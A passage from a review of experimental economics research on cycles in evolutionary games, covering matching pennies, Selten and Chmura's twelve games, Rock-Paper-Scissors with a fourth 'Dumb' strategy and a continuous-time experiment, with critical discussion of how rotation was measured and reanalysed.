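|---|---|---|---|
| Lower right: p > ¼, q < ½ | A | A | p rises, q rises |
| Upper right: p > ¼, q > ½ | B | A | p falls, q rises |
| Upper left: p < ¼, q > ½ | B | B | p falls, q falls |
| Lower left: p < ¼, q < ½ | A | B | p rises, q falls |

With p on the horizontal axis, the state rotates counter-clockwise, moving up through the right-hand side of the square, left across the top, down the left-hand side and right across the bottom. The only assumption needed to derive this is that each group moves towards its better action. The groups' speeds affect the shape of the path but not its direction of rotation.

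### Friedman's short runs

*Equilibrium in evolutionary games* (Friedman, 1996) reported 26 sessions with 6 to 24 players each. Players faced the same conditions for runs of 10 to 16 periods before the payoffs or the groups changed. Some runs used random pairwise matching and others mean matching. In some runs, each player's screen displayed the full distribution of the opposing group's past choices, while in others players knew only their own past actions and payoffs.

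Bouchez and Friedman, summarising more than 300 such runs, counted a half-run as tightly settled if the number of players choosing an action differed from its median by less than one player on average, and as loosely settled if it differed by less than two. Over 70% of second halves were tightly settled and over 98% loosely settled. About 79% of the loosely settled second halves were also loosely at a Nash equilibrium. These figures cover all the types of game that Friedman used, including games with a dominant action. The half-runs that were loosely but not tightly settled came mainly from two-population games with a unique equilibrium, which include matching-pennies games. A group that is cycling can also count as loosely settled, since two players are a quarter of a group of eight.

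The first four Buyer-Seller runs followed noticeably different paths. All four withheld the history of play, and two relabelled the actions without changing the predicted direction.

| Run | Matching | Path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mean | Counter-clockwise spiral moving away from equilibrium |
| 2 | Mean | Two counter-clockwise loops, neither growing nor shrinking |
| 3 | Random pairwise | At best a weak drift towards equilibrium |
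| 4 | Mean | Counter-clockwise spiral, possibly converging |

The three runs with mean matching went in the predicted direction. Ten periods are too few to show whether these loops would have lasted, and Bouchez and Friedman drew the paths as two-period moving averages, which makes them look smoother than the choices were. Across all the experiments, play settled faster under mean matching and faster when players could see the history.

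Friedman also found that individual randomising explained mixed equilibria poorly. In Hawk-Dove, a game played within one population, some players consistently chose one action and others consistently chose the other. Friedman called this way of producing a mixed equilibrium "purification".

*Does Minimax Work?* (Binmore, Swierzbinski and Proulx, 2001) reported experimental support for minimax in two-person zero-sum games. Okano lists the same experiment among those in which individual behaviour was inconsistent with the theory. Both descriptions can be right, because group averages can be close to equilibrium even when individual players' frequencies vary far more than minimax allows. *Periodic frequencies of the cycles in 2 × 2 games* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2012) cites this experiment and Friedman's as early support for cycles, but notes that such work rarely measured the cycles definitively.

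Nash equilibrium does not always predict even average play well. In *On the Empirical Relevance of Correlated Equilibrium*, Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2022) studied a game resembling matching pennies in which the players' total payoff depends on which actions they choose. Average play was more efficient than the game's unique Nash equilibrium and came close to a correlated equilibrium, in which the players' choices are statistically linked and neither player gains by departing from the pattern. The researchers found that estimated models of adaptive play could reproduce much of this behaviour.

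### Selten and Chmura's twelve games

Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura published a much larger experiment in 2008, with 864 participants in 108 groups of eight, each split into two populations of four. In each of 200 rounds, every participant played against a randomly drawn member of the other population. There were twelve games, six of which were constant-sum, meaning the two players' payoffs add up to the same total whatever they do. Twelve groups played each constant-sum game, and six groups played each of the other games.

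Selten and Chmura compared five stationary concepts, each of which predicts a fixed frequency for every action: Nash equilibrium, quantal response equilibrium, two concepts based on players' samples of past play, and one based on regret after a round. Nash equilibrium fitted the average frequencies worst. None of the five concepts predicts the order in which actions occur, so the comparison did not test for cycles.

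Game 6 shows the general form of the payoffs, with the first population's payoff listed first.

| Game 6 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 7, 1 | 1, 7 |
| Down | 3, 5 | 8, 0 |

In equilibrium, 5/11 of the first population play Up and 7/11 of the second play Left. Game 12 is the same except that the first population gets 2 extra points whenever the opponent plays Right, and the second gets 2 extra whenever the opponent plays Up. Players cannot affect their own bonus, so the equilibrium does not change. Each of the other constant-sum games has a partner that adds this kind of bonus.

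Xu and colleagues reanalyzed these data to look for rotation. With four players in each population, the 25 possible states form a five-by-five grid. They drew a line, called a tripwire, from the equilibrium to the lower edge of the grid, and joined the states in successive rounds with straight segments. A segment counted as +1 if it crossed the line counter-clockwise, −1 if it crossed clockwise, and half as much if it started or ended on the line. The total is the net number of laps, and dividing it by the number of rounds gives the frequency.

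In all twelve games the average net count was clockwise, as the replicator dynamics predict, and in eleven it differed significantly from zero. The exception was game 9, which only six groups played and in which the predicted rotation is slow. Groups in game 6 completed about ten net laps on average. The rotation did not differ significantly between the first and second hundred rounds, so it did not fade as the players gained experience.

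An inconsistency in Xu and colleagues' paper affects the evidence on the direction of rotation. The payoffs of game 1 imply equilibrium shares of 0.09 for the first population and 0.91 for the second, but the paper's table reverses them, as it does for the other games. Swapping a graph's axes turns a clockwise path into a counter-clockwise one, so the reported agreement on direction holds only if Xu and colleagues did not make the same swap when they plotted the data. In either case, a net count well away from zero is evidence of rotation.

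### Measured and predicted periods

Xu and colleagues compared the measured frequencies with two versions of the replicator dynamics. The adjusted version divides each growth rate by the population's average payoff. Converting the frequencies to periods gives the number of rounds per net lap, if one unit of time in the equations equals one round. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the constant-sum game.

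| Games | Standard replicator | Adjusted replicator | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 7 | 62, 65 | 63, 150 |
| 2 and 8 | 3 | 22, 24 | 50, 43 |
| 3 and 9 | 4 | 31, 34 | 73, 86 |
| 4 and 10 | 3 | 17, 19 | 34, 32 |
| 5 and 11 | 3 | 12, 14 | 24, 17 |
| 6 and 12 | 2 | 9, 11 | 20, 22 |

Both versions rank the games by frequency fairly well. When Xu and colleagues regressed measured frequency on predicted frequency, the slope was 0.157 for the standard version and 0.519 for the adjusted one, both clearly different from zero. They were puzzled that neither slope was close to one. But the replicator equation doesn't specify how much of its time passes in a round, so the slope may only measure the speed of adjustment. Relative frequencies are a fairer test. The measured frequency was nine times as high in the fastest game as in the slowest. The adjusted version predicts a ratio of about seven,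 and the standard version predicts three.

Xu and colleagues also warned that the match could be a coincidence, because the distance of the equilibrium from the centre of the grid explained the measured frequencies about as well as the standard replicator dynamics did. They did not know why. The payoffs supply a reason. In all twelve games, the difference in payoff between a player's two actions changes by 11 points as the opposing population moves entirely from one action to the other. If x and y are the equilibrium shares, the standard replicator frequency is then

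f = (11/2π) √[x(1 − x) y(1 − y)].

In these games, the predicted frequency of rotation depends only on where the equilibrium is, and it is lower near an edge. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the replicator rule from any other reason play might rotate more slowly there. A better test would keep the equilibrium fixed and change the strength of the incentives.

The paired games provide a small test of this kind for the adjusted rule. The bonuses raise average payoffs without changing the equilibrium, so the adjusted rule predicts slower rotation in games 7 to 12 than in their partners. Measured rotation was slower in three pairs and faster in the other three, but the predicted differences are less than 20%, and the measurements are too noisy to rule them out.

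Xu and colleagues found no significant change in the radius of the cycles either, but their method barely measures amplitude. They gave crossings in opposite directions opposite signs before averaging their distances from equilibrium, so the distances largely cancelled out. The largest average was 0.035, although neighbouring states on the grid are 0.25 apart.

### Rules that predict the same direction

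Players who randomise independently at fixed probabilities produce no net rotation, whatever those probabilities are. The cycles in Selten and Chmura's data are therefore evidence against independent randomising under quantal response equilibrium as much as under Nash equilibrium. They do not show which rule players follow instead. *Testability of evolutionary game dynamics based on experimental economics data* (Wang, Chen and Wang, 2016) compared 15 adjustment rules for Rock-Paper-Scissors and found that all of them predict the same direction of rotation.

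Persistent cycles do not show which rule people follow, because a small group can keep cycling under either the logit or the replicator rule. Only the logit loops should shrink, but in a population of four, one person's choice moves the state by 25 percentage points. Random choices therefore keep pushing the state away from its resting point, and the logit rule then moves it around that point again.

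The frequency of rotation does not separate the two rules well either. Near its resting point, the logit rule gives the formula above multiplied by the precision λ, with quantal response shares in place of Nash shares. Both rules predict slower rotation when their shares are close to zero or one. A slope below one could reflect frequent errors or slow adjustment. Xu and colleagues tested only the two replicator versions on these data.

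Comparing rotation at different places in the state space is more informative. Xu and Wang (2012), in *Do cycles dissipate when subjects must choose simultaneously?*, suggested counting crossings at two tripwires in Rock-Paper-Scissors. The replicator dynamics predict equally consistent rotation at both, but the Brown-von Neumann-Nash dynamics, another standard rule, do not. Wang and colleagues compared the rules more fully on Rock-Paper-Scissors data, using the speed and strength of rotation in each small region. Of the six rules without adjustable parameters, the replicator and best response dynamics were in the worst-performing group. The projection dynamics, in which an action's share grows by its payoff minus the simple average of all the actions' payoffs, however many people use each one, performed best.

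## Rock-Paper-Scissors with a fourth strategy

The TASP and Nash equilibrium predictions are much further apart in the games in *Testing the TASP* than in U_a. Cason and colleagues added a fourth strategy, called Dumb, to Rock-Paper-Scissors. In the Nash equilibrium, people play Dumb half the time, but the TASP predicts that nobody plays it in the unstable version of the game.

The tables give the points that the player choosing the row earns.

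| Unstable game | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Dumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 90 | 0 | 120 | 20 |
| Paper | 120 | 90 | 0 | 20 |
| Scissors | 0 | 120 | 90 | 20 |
| Dumb | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

| Stable game | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Dumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 60 | 0 | 150 | 20 |
| Paper | 150 | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Scissors | 0 | 150 | 60 | 20 |
| Dumb | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

### Why Dumb is common at equilibrium and absent from the cycle

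Dumb is never the best reply to a single action. Dumb pays 90 against Rock, while Paper pays 120 or 150. There is also a better reply than Dumb to both Paper and Scissors. Dumb pays nothing against Dumb, while the other three actions pay 20.

Dumb does better against a mixture. Suppose a share d of the population plays Dumb and the rest divide equally among Rock, Paper and Scissors. In both games, each of those three then earns 70(1 − d) + 20d = 70 − 50d, and Dumb earns 90(1 − d). Dumb earns more than the other three when d is below one half and less when d is above it. At d = ½ all four actions earn 45, so the Nash equilibrium is one sixth each for Rock, Paper and Scissors and one half for Dumb.

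This calculation assumes that Rock, Paper and Scissors stay equally common, which they do not in the unstable game. As d approaches one half, Dumb's advantage over the average of the other three shrinks to zero, so a small excess of Rock is enough to make Paper the best reply. From then on, no player who revises their strategy chooses Dumb, so its share falls. Draws pay 90, more than the 70 that an even mixture of Rock, Paper and Scissors earns against itself, so the imbalance among the three grows as it does in U_a. The best available payoff rises towards 90, while Dumb pays 90(1 − d), which is less than 90 as long as anyone plays it.

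The population ends up on a Shapley triangle where no one plays Dumb. At each corner, one action has a share of 69% and the other two have 23% and 8%. The population spends equal time on each side, so the TASP puts one third on each of Rock, Paper and Scissors. In the stable game, a draw pays only 60, imbalances die out, and the best response dynamics converge to the Nash equilibrium.

Even in the unstable game, a group that starts by choosing more or less at random should play more Dumb at first and less later. Cason and colleagues show that Dumb is the best reply throughout a pyramid of states whose base is the Shapley triangle and whose tip is the Nash equilibrium. Such a group starts near the state in which all four actions are equally common, which lies inside the pyramid.

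### What higher pay should do

People make errors, so a share of exactly 50% or exactly zero was never likely. Predictions about differences between treatments are more useful, and those of quantal response equilibrium (QRE) and learning theory conflict.

When Rock, Paper and Scissors are equally common, each action's payoff is the same in both games, so the two games have the same QRE at any given precision. Dumb's share in this QRE rises from 25%, when choices are uniformly random, towards 50% as precision increases. Raising the pay has the same effect as raising the precision, so it should increase Dumb's share in both games.

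Learning theory makes the same prediction as the QRE in the stable game. In the unstable game, it does so only up to a precision of about 0.17, where the QRE becomes unstable and Dumb's share is roughly 40%. Above that threshold, learning theory predicts that play cycles and that Dumb becomes rarer as precision rises.

| | Nash equilibrium | QRE | Learning theory with the TASP |
|---|---|---|---|
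| Dumb in the unstable game | 50% | 25% to 50% | Towards 0 |
| Dumb in the stable game | 50% | The same as in the unstable game | Near the QRE |
| Effect of higher pay, unstable game | None | More Dumb | Less Dumb |
| Effect of higher pay, stable game | None | More Dumb | More Dumb |

These results hold in the limit of large populations and long memories. In simulations with 12 players and 80 rounds, the two games still diverged as predicted, at a precision somewhat below 0.17.

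### The experiment

Cason and colleagues ran twelve sessions of 12 students each, three for every combination of game and pay rate. Players earned $5 per 100 points at the high rate and $2 at the low rate, plus an extra $10 for taking part in the low-rate sessions. Each session lasted 80 rounds, except one that a tornado warning ended after 70. Players were paid for ten rounds chosen by rolling dice.

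In each round, players chose an action and estimated the probability that their opponent would choose each one. The computer then paired them at random. Accurate predictions earned up to 10 points, little enough that players had no strong reason to misstate their predictions to hedge against a bad result in the game. Afterwards, each player saw their opponent's action, their own earnings and how many of the 12 players had chosen each action.

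| Treatment | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Dumb | Dumb, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable, high pay | 23% | 23% | 28% | 26% | 36% |
| Unstable, low pay | 22% | 20% | 21% | 37% | 44% |
| Stable, high pay | 18% | 23% | 21% | 38% | 43% |
| Stable, low pay | 17% | 20% | 20% | 42% | 43% |

Dumb was rarest in the unstable game with high pay, as learning theory predicts. To estimate long-run play in each treatment, Cason and colleagues fitted a model in which the rate of Dumb moves from a starting value to a long-run one. For a typical player, the long-run rate was 26% in the unstable high-pay treatment. In the other three it was 40%, 44% and 53%, none significantly different from 50%. With high pay, the difference between the two games was significant at the 3% level. Neither Nash equilibrium nor QRE allows for such a difference.

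The model treats players as the source of variation and assumes the same long-run rate for all three sessions in a treatment, but players in a session respond to one another. If each session were one observation, the one-tailed p-value would be 0.05 even if the three sessions in one treatment were perfectly separated from the three in the other.

The effect of pay is less clear. Subjects played Dumb less often at higher pay in both games, but neither difference was statistically significant. QRE predicts the opposite effect in the unstable game, and both theories predict the opposite in the stable game. Because Dumb also fell in the stable game, part of its fall in the unstable game may not be due to instability.

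### Closer to uniform play than to either prediction

The straight-line distance between two sets of shares is the square root of the sum of squared differences. For the unstable high-pay treatment, the average of play over all rounds was at these distances from the candidates:

| Prediction | Distance, all rounds | Distance, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| TASP | 0.31 | 0.41 |
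| Each action a quarter of the time | 0.04 | 0.13 |

Nash equilibrium was slightly closer than the TASP over the whole session and much closer by the end. In their 2013 paper on continuous time, Cason and colleagues wrote that the averages in this treatment were "slightly better explained by TASP than by Nash equilibrium", which is hard to reconcile with the shares they had published. Nash equilibrium is also closer if we add up the absolute differences, or if we look only at Dumb, whose share was 24 points from the Nash prediction and 26 from the TASP. The TASP did better at ranking the treatments. Cason and colleagues were more guarded in the abstract of the published 2010 article, where they wrote that "Dumb is played too frequently in all treatments".

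Uniform play fitted best, and QRE predicts uniform play when players ignore payoffs. But QRE doesn't explain why players would choose more randomly when the stakes are two and a half times as high, so ignoring payoffs would be a natural explanation of the 26% only if this were the sole treatment.

People in the laboratory can also keep playing a strategy that isn't worth playing. In an earlier experiment, van Huyck, Rankin and Battalio (1999, *What Does it Take to Eliminate the use of a Strategy*) tried to stop people using an action that earns less than some mixture of the others, whatever the opponent does. They had difficulty finding any design that eliminated it completely, and the treatment that just paid money worked worst. Dumb is a better action than the one they studied because it is sometimes the best reply.

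### Beliefs and the longer sessions

Learning theory also predicts that beliefs in the unstable game should keep changing after average play has settled. Cason and colleagues measured how much each player's stated probabilities changed from one round to the next. From the first 40 rounds to the rest, these changes shrank by 20% to 27% in three of the treatments, but by only 2% in the unstable high-pay treatment. This is some of the best evidence for learning theory in the experiment, because it comes from the treatment in which Dumb was rare and does not depend on how often anyone played Dumb.

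The content of the beliefs is less favourable to fictitious play, which predicts that beliefs should leave the pyramid in which Dumb is the best reply. In most periods of the unstable sessions, between a third and two thirds of players held beliefs inside it, and this share did not fall substantially in any session. Players chose Dumb 41% of the time when their beliefs made it the best reply and 26% of the time when they did not, so they responded to their beliefs, but weakly.

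Against the average shares of each action in the unstable high-pay treatment, Dumb would have earned about 66 points and Rock, the next best action, about 59. A player who based beliefs on the average of all past play would therefore have kept choosing Dumb. Most players seem to have formed beliefs roughly this way, since the best-fitting rule for 92 of the 144 weighted all past rounds equally.

Dumb was still becoming more common when the sessions ended, so Cason and colleagues ran six new sessions of 160 rounds each, four of them with the unstable game, using 72 new players and high pay throughout. They collected beliefs only in the first 40 rounds or not at all, which made no detectable difference to play. In the unstable game, Dumb rose at first and then levelled off or fell, staying between 33% and 40% over the last 80 rounds. The estimated long-run rate for a typical player was 32%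 in the unstable game, significantly below one half, and 56% in the stable game, not significantly different from one half. The difference between the games therefore persisted in the longer sessions. The TASP also failed again as a point prediction, since average play over the last 40 rounds lay inside the pyramid in all four unstable sessions.

### Players who hardly respond to payoffs

Every account of these results has difficulty explaining the size of the response to payoffs. Cason and colleagues fitted a learning model called experience-weighted attraction, which Camerer and Ho developed to combine fictitious play with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, people repeat actions that have paid them well and do not think about opponents. One parameter of the combined model is the weight players give to forgone payoffs, meaning what they would have earned from actions they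 did not choose. This weight is 1 in fictitious play.

The estimate was zero in all four treatments. When the model allowed players to differ, the highest estimate was 0.11. The players seem to have learned from what they earned and ignored what they could have earned, although the payoff table was on the screen and they had just seen their opponent's action.

Fictitious play with errors predicts individual choices poorly. The likelihoods that Cason and colleagues report imply that it typically assigned a probability of about 26% to the action a player then chose, compared with 33% to 35% for the more general model. Guessing at random among four actions gives 25%.

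Estimated precision was also low, ranging from 0.01 to 0.07 depending on the treatment and the version of the model, against a threshold of 0.17. Under fictitious play with errors, the estimates were between 0.012 and 0.030, so a player choosing between two actions whose payoffs differed by ten points picked the better one 53% to 57% of the time. For 20 of the 144 players, the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that choices were completely random. Precision did not rise consistently with pay.

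At such values the unstable game should have settled at its QRE, with the same amount of Dumb as the stable game, and higher pay should have produced more Dumb. The theory predicts the observed ranking of treatments for values on the other side of the threshold from the estimates. Cason and colleagues point out that Dumb was rarer in their simulations of the unstable game than the theory predicts, even at fairly low precision, which may account for some of the difference. Pure reinforcement learning does not help explain the results, because in their simulations it led to 30% to 35% Dumb in both games.

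They suggested that players might have overlooked the payoff differences, or that the learning model might be wrong. The first explanation is plausible because the stakes were small. Dumb's seven-point advantage over Rock was worth 36 cents at the high pay rate if the dice selected that round for payment, and less than 5 cents on average. Their next experiment, in continuous time, displayed the current payoff of every option on the screen.

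### Rotation in the same data

Cason and colleagues did not rely on tests for cycles in 2010, and in 2013 they described the earlier paper as reporting no evidence of them. A reanalysis by Wang (2013), in *Cyclic motions in Dekel-Scotchmer Game Experiments*, found cycles in all four treatments. (Dekel and Scotchmer introduced games of this type in 1992.)

Wang measured rotation using angular momentum, a quantity from physics. It is the cross product of the population states in two successive rounds, both measured from the point where all actions are equally common. The length of this vector equals the area that the two states span, and its direction gives the plane and sense of rotation. If movements in opposite directions cancel, the vectors average to zero. In every treatment, the average showed rotation from Rock to Paper to Scissors, with no significant rotation involving Dumb.

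| Treatment | Strength of rotation (×1,000) | Change from the first 40 rounds to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable, high pay | 12.2 | 7.1 to 6.9 |
| Unstable, low pay | 7.9 | 7.5 to 1.7 |
| Stable, high pay | 8.7 | 5.1 to 4.3 |
| Stable, low pay | 6.6 | 4.9 to 2.7 |

The last and middle columns use different scales, so only changes within the last column can be compared. Rotation was strongest and most persistent in the treatment where beliefs also did not settle. Only the unstable low-pay treatment showed a significant decline, which Wang had not expected.

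The evidence that play rotates is stronger than the evidence for the ranking. Wang's tests treat more than 200 successive moves in each treatment as independent observations, although each move starts where the last one ended. Even so, the comparison between the stable and unstable games at high pay was significant at the 10% level on only one of three components. Play also rotated in the stable game, so cycles alone don't show that a game is unstable. As in the matching-pennies experiments, random choices in a small group can sustain a cycle that would otherwise fade.

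### Fixed pairs and three strategies

An earlier experiment had run into the same difficulty. Engle-Warnick and Hopkins (2006), in *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, had 128 students in Montreal play one of two three-action games for 100 rounds against a fixed opponent. In the unstable game, both players had these payoffs:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 108 | 324 |
| 2 | 432 | 0 | 108 |
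| 3 | 108 | 405 | 0 |

In the stable game, one player kept these payoffs, while the other did best by matching the opponent's action. That makes it a rescaled zero-sum game, in which fictitious play with errors converges. Each game also had a high-pay version, with incentives about 1.8 times as large. The researchers calculated that the unstable game might be stable at low pay, given typical estimates of precision, but should be unstable at high pay.

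Engle-Warnick and Hopkins kept pairs fixed, which let them treat each pair as an independent observation but also gave players a chance to cooperate over time. To discourage cooperation, they showed each player the full history of both players' choices but only that player's own payoffs.

Average play settled after about 25 rounds in every treatment.

| Unstable game | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
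|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| TASP | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Observed, low pay | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Observed, high pay | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Engle-Warnick and Hopkins described these averages as close to equilibrium. The averages are even closer to the TASP, but that is weak support for it. Players with the same payoffs in the stable game also used action 3 less often than the equilibrium share of 48%, at about 35%. A general tendency to use all three actions about equally would explain both results.

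Although average play was steady, players reacted to their opponent's last move. In the unstable game at low pay, they chose action 2 in 36% of all rounds but in 51% of rounds after the opponent had chosen action 1, to which action 2 is the best reply. Players responded similarly in every treatment. As a result, the two players in the unstable game chose the same action, which paid both nothing, in only 23% of rounds at low pay and 27% at high pay, compared with about a third if they had chosen independently.

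Learning theory predicts that these reactions will be strongest in the unstable game at high pay, but they were at least as strong in the stable game at high pay. The changes over time fit the theory better. From the first half to the second, the correlation between the two players' choices rose in the unstable game and fell in the stable game, though only slightly at high pay. Engle-Warnick and Hopkins thought the data best fit fictitious play by players who make many errors and have short memories. Short memories make play cycle in stable games as well as unstable ones.

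Tang (1996), in *Anticipatory Learning in Two-Person Games*, had earlier compared stable and unstable equilibria in three games with three actions per player. Tang was testing Reinhard Selten's theory that players may respond to what they expect an opponent to do next, as well as to past play. Cason and colleagues cite the version published in 2001 as finding no strong difference between stable and unstable games. In a summary of the working paper, however, Tang describes a "sharp contrast", with frequencies varying less between sessions and moving more smoothly in the stable case. Average play did not match the Nash equilibrium in any of the games. In a companion analysis of individual players, Tang found that many did not choose independently from round to round, and that simple best replies explained their choices better than anticipation did.

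## Rock-Paper-Scissors in continuous time

The players in *Testing the TASP* chose in rounds and paid little attention to what other actions would have earned. In their next experiment, published in 2014, Cason and colleagues displayed the current payoff of every option and let players change their choices at any moment. They used three games, S, U_a and U_b, with the same Nash equilibrium. Best response dynamics predict counter-clockwise loops that die out in S, counter-clockwise loops that last in U_a, and clockwise loops that last in U_b.

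### The screen and the treatments

The 88 players were students at Purdue University and the University of California, Santa Cruz, who took part in 11 sessions of eight people. Each session had one practice period and 25 paid periods of 180 seconds. Players earned about $25 on average. Cason and colleagues used mean matching.

The screen showed a triangle whose corners represented the three actions, neutrally labelled A, B and C. Players clicked on a corner to choose an action, or inside the triangle to choose a mixture. A heat map on the triangle showed what each point would earn against the group's current play. A mixture earns the weighted average of what its actions earn, so the best corner was always a best reply, and players could find it quickly. Other panels plotted the player's own choices and earnings over time beside the group's averages.

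There were four treatments for how players could move:

| Treatment | Available choices | How a choice takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous slow | Any mixture | Moves steadily towards the click, taking 10 seconds from corner to corner |
| Continuous instant | Any mixture | Moves to the click within about 50 milliseconds |
| Discrete mixed | Any mixture | Changes once in each of 20 subperiods of nine seconds |
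| Discrete pure | One action | Changes once in each of 20 subperiods of nine seconds |

The heat map changed every 200 milliseconds in the continuous treatments, while in the discrete ones it stayed fixed for nine seconds and showed payoffs against the group's choices in the previous subperiod.

Each group played five periods under one treatment and then switched to a different game, usually with a different way of moving. Cason and colleagues combined S and U_a with all four ways of moving and U_b only with continuous slow, which they expected to produce the clearest cycles. That made nine treatments, each played by six groups. They varied the order of treatments so that each came early in some sessions and late in others. With six groups, a two-sided test that treats each group as one observation cannot give a p-value much below 0.03, even if the effect has the same direction in all six.

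### Counting rotation with a tripwire

The cycle rotation index (CRI) measures how consistently a group circles in one direction. Cason and colleagues calculated it for each period as follows:

1. Plot the group's average choice once a second, or once a subperiod in the discrete treatments. The share of the first action (Rock in S and U_a) goes on the horizontal axis and the share of the second (Paper) on the vertical axis.
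2. Draw a tripwire from the equilibrium at (0.25, 0.25) straight down to the edge of the triangle at (0.25, 0).
3. Count each move across the tripwire from left to right as counter-clockwise and each move from right to left as clockwise.
4. Subtract the clockwise crossings from the counter-clockwise ones and divide by the total number of crossings.

For example, a move from 20% Rock and 15% Paper to 30% Rock and 5% Paper crosses the tripwire from left to right, at the point where Paper is 10%. If a period has eight such crossings and two in the other direction, the index is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. If players randomise independently with fixed probabilities, the index should average zero. The index doesn't measure the number or size of the loops, so it equals 1 whether a period has one crossing or thirty, as long as they are all counter-clockwise.

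Wang, Zhu and Xu (2013), in *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"*, found two errors in the program that counted the crossings. The program checked whether the midpoint of a move was below the equilibrium, instead of the point where the move met the tripwire. It also ignored moves that started or ended exactly on the tripwire, which Wang, Zhu and Xu counted as half a crossing each. The second error matters most in the discrete pure treatment, because the group's share of Rock is exactly 0.25 whenever two of the eight players choose Rock. If everyone randomises at the equilibrium probabilities, this happens in 31% of subperiods.

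The table gives Wang, Zhu and Xu's corrected crossings per period, with the original and corrected indices. The original figures come from Cason and colleagues' 2012 working paper.

| Treatment | Counter-clockwise | Clockwise | Original CRI | Corrected CRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, continuous slow | 9.4 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| S, continuous instant | 25.2 | 5.5 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| S, discrete mixed | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
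| S, discrete pure | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.04 | 0.13 |
| U_a, continuous slow | 8.2 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| U_a, continuous instant | 31.9 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| U_a, discrete mixed | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| U_a, discrete pure | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| U_b, continuous slow | 0.3 | 8.5 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

Kevin He's 2014 lecture slides on the experiment by Cason and colleagues give 0.92 for U_a in the continuous instant treatment. The slides match the working paper on every other original index.

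### The direction of rotation

All the indices for U_a and U_b, and both continuous-time indices for S, differed significantly from zero and had the predicted sign. The sign reversed in U_b, which is U_a with two labels swapped. This reversal is especially good evidence that payoffs caused the rotation, because a habit of moving around the screen in one direction would have produced the same sign in both games. Under each of the four ways of moving, the index was significantly higher in U_a than in S.

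Rotation in the continuous instant treatment does not depend on where the tripwire is. Wang and colleagues, who compared 15 adjustment rules, took the data from this treatment, divided the triangle into small cells, and found counter-clockwise movement in almost every cell the groups visited in both games.

In U_a, a net lap took about 22 seconds in the slow treatment and six seconds in the instant one. Cason and colleagues had conjectured that play would circle at the same frequency in all three games. They found no significant difference in frequency between S and the unstable games in any treatment, but their estimates were noisy, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

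### Whether the stable game cycles in discrete time

Only the two discrete treatments of S are in dispute. In the abstract of the published article, Cason and colleagues wrote that their discrete treatments replicated earlier results showing "weak or no cycles". Wang, Zhu and Xu argued that every treatment had significant cycles. Correcting the program did not resolve the dispute, because with the tripwire at the Nash equilibrium the p-values for S were still 0.116 for discrete mixed and 0.753 for discrete pure.

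They then moved the tripwire. A group can circle around its own average, which may differ from the equilibrium. In the discrete pure treatment of S, the average share of Paper was 32%, so a small loop around the average could pass above the tripwire and go uncounted. Wang, Zhu and Xu tried tripwires throughout the triangle and reported one for each treatment:

| Treatment of S | Top of tripwire (Rock, Paper) | Average play (Rock, Paper) | CRI | p-value |
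|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete mixed | 0.23, 0.26 | 0.24, 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.035 |
| Discrete pure | 0.22, 0.40 | 0.25, 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.028 |

These p-values are too low because they aren't corrected for the number of tripwire positions Wang, Zhu and Xu tried. The more places someone puts a tripwire, the more likely one of them is to show consistent rotation by chance. They justified their choices by saying that both positions were close to average play, but the one for discrete pure is eight percentage points above it. A tripwire at the observed average would have been a more natural choice, but they did not report the result for one. They also reported significant net numbers of laps, but counted them with the same two tripwires.

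The evidence for discrete mixed is still fairly good. Moving the tripwire a little barely changed the index, and five of the six groups had a positive net count, while the sixth had none. For discrete pure, clockwise and counter-clockwise crossings were equal in number at the original tripwire, and at the new one there were 3.3 clockwise and 4.1 counter-clockwise.

Failing to find cycles in such short records is also weak evidence that there are none. In ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, where it took more than 100 rounds to detect rotation, Xu and Wang found an average index of only 0.17. Each group in a discrete treatment of S made only 95 moves, and there were six groups instead of twelve.

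Wang, Zhu and Xu say that Cason and colleagues confirmed at a conference that they had made the counting errors. IDEAS, an index of economics research, lists the comment among works citing Cason and colleagues' working paper, but lists no reply.

It is also unclear from the experiment how much the heat map contributed to the cycles. He suggested in his slides that it encourages players to choose the best reply to the current state without thinking ahead, as the best response dynamics assume. The map alone was not enough to produce regular cycles in S, because the discrete treatments included it too and did not produce them. But since every treatment included the map, we cannot tell whether continuous time would produce the same cycles without it.

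### The size of the cycles

Cason and colleagues defined amplitude as the average squared distance between the group's current mixture and the Nash equilibrium. A value of 0.04 corresponds to a typical distance of 0.2. They left out of their table the first period under each treatment, when habits from the previous game might still have affected play.

| | Continuous slow | Continuous instant | Discrete mixed | Discrete pure |
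|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.093 |
| U_a | 0.044 | 0.112 | 0.089 | 0.129 |
| U_b | 0.048 | | | |

Amplitude was significantly larger in U_a than in S under every way of moving. Nash equilibrium gives no reason to expect this difference.

The other predictions about cycle size were less accurate. The predicted amplitude on the Shapley triangle is 0.187 in the 2013 version of the paper and 0.181 in the 2012 version, while integrating along the sides of the triangle gives 0.182. The observed amplitude was significantly lower in every treatment, and in the slow treatments of U_a and U_b the typical distance from equilibrium was only half as large as on the triangle. The replicator dynamics are even less accurate because they predict wider cycles.

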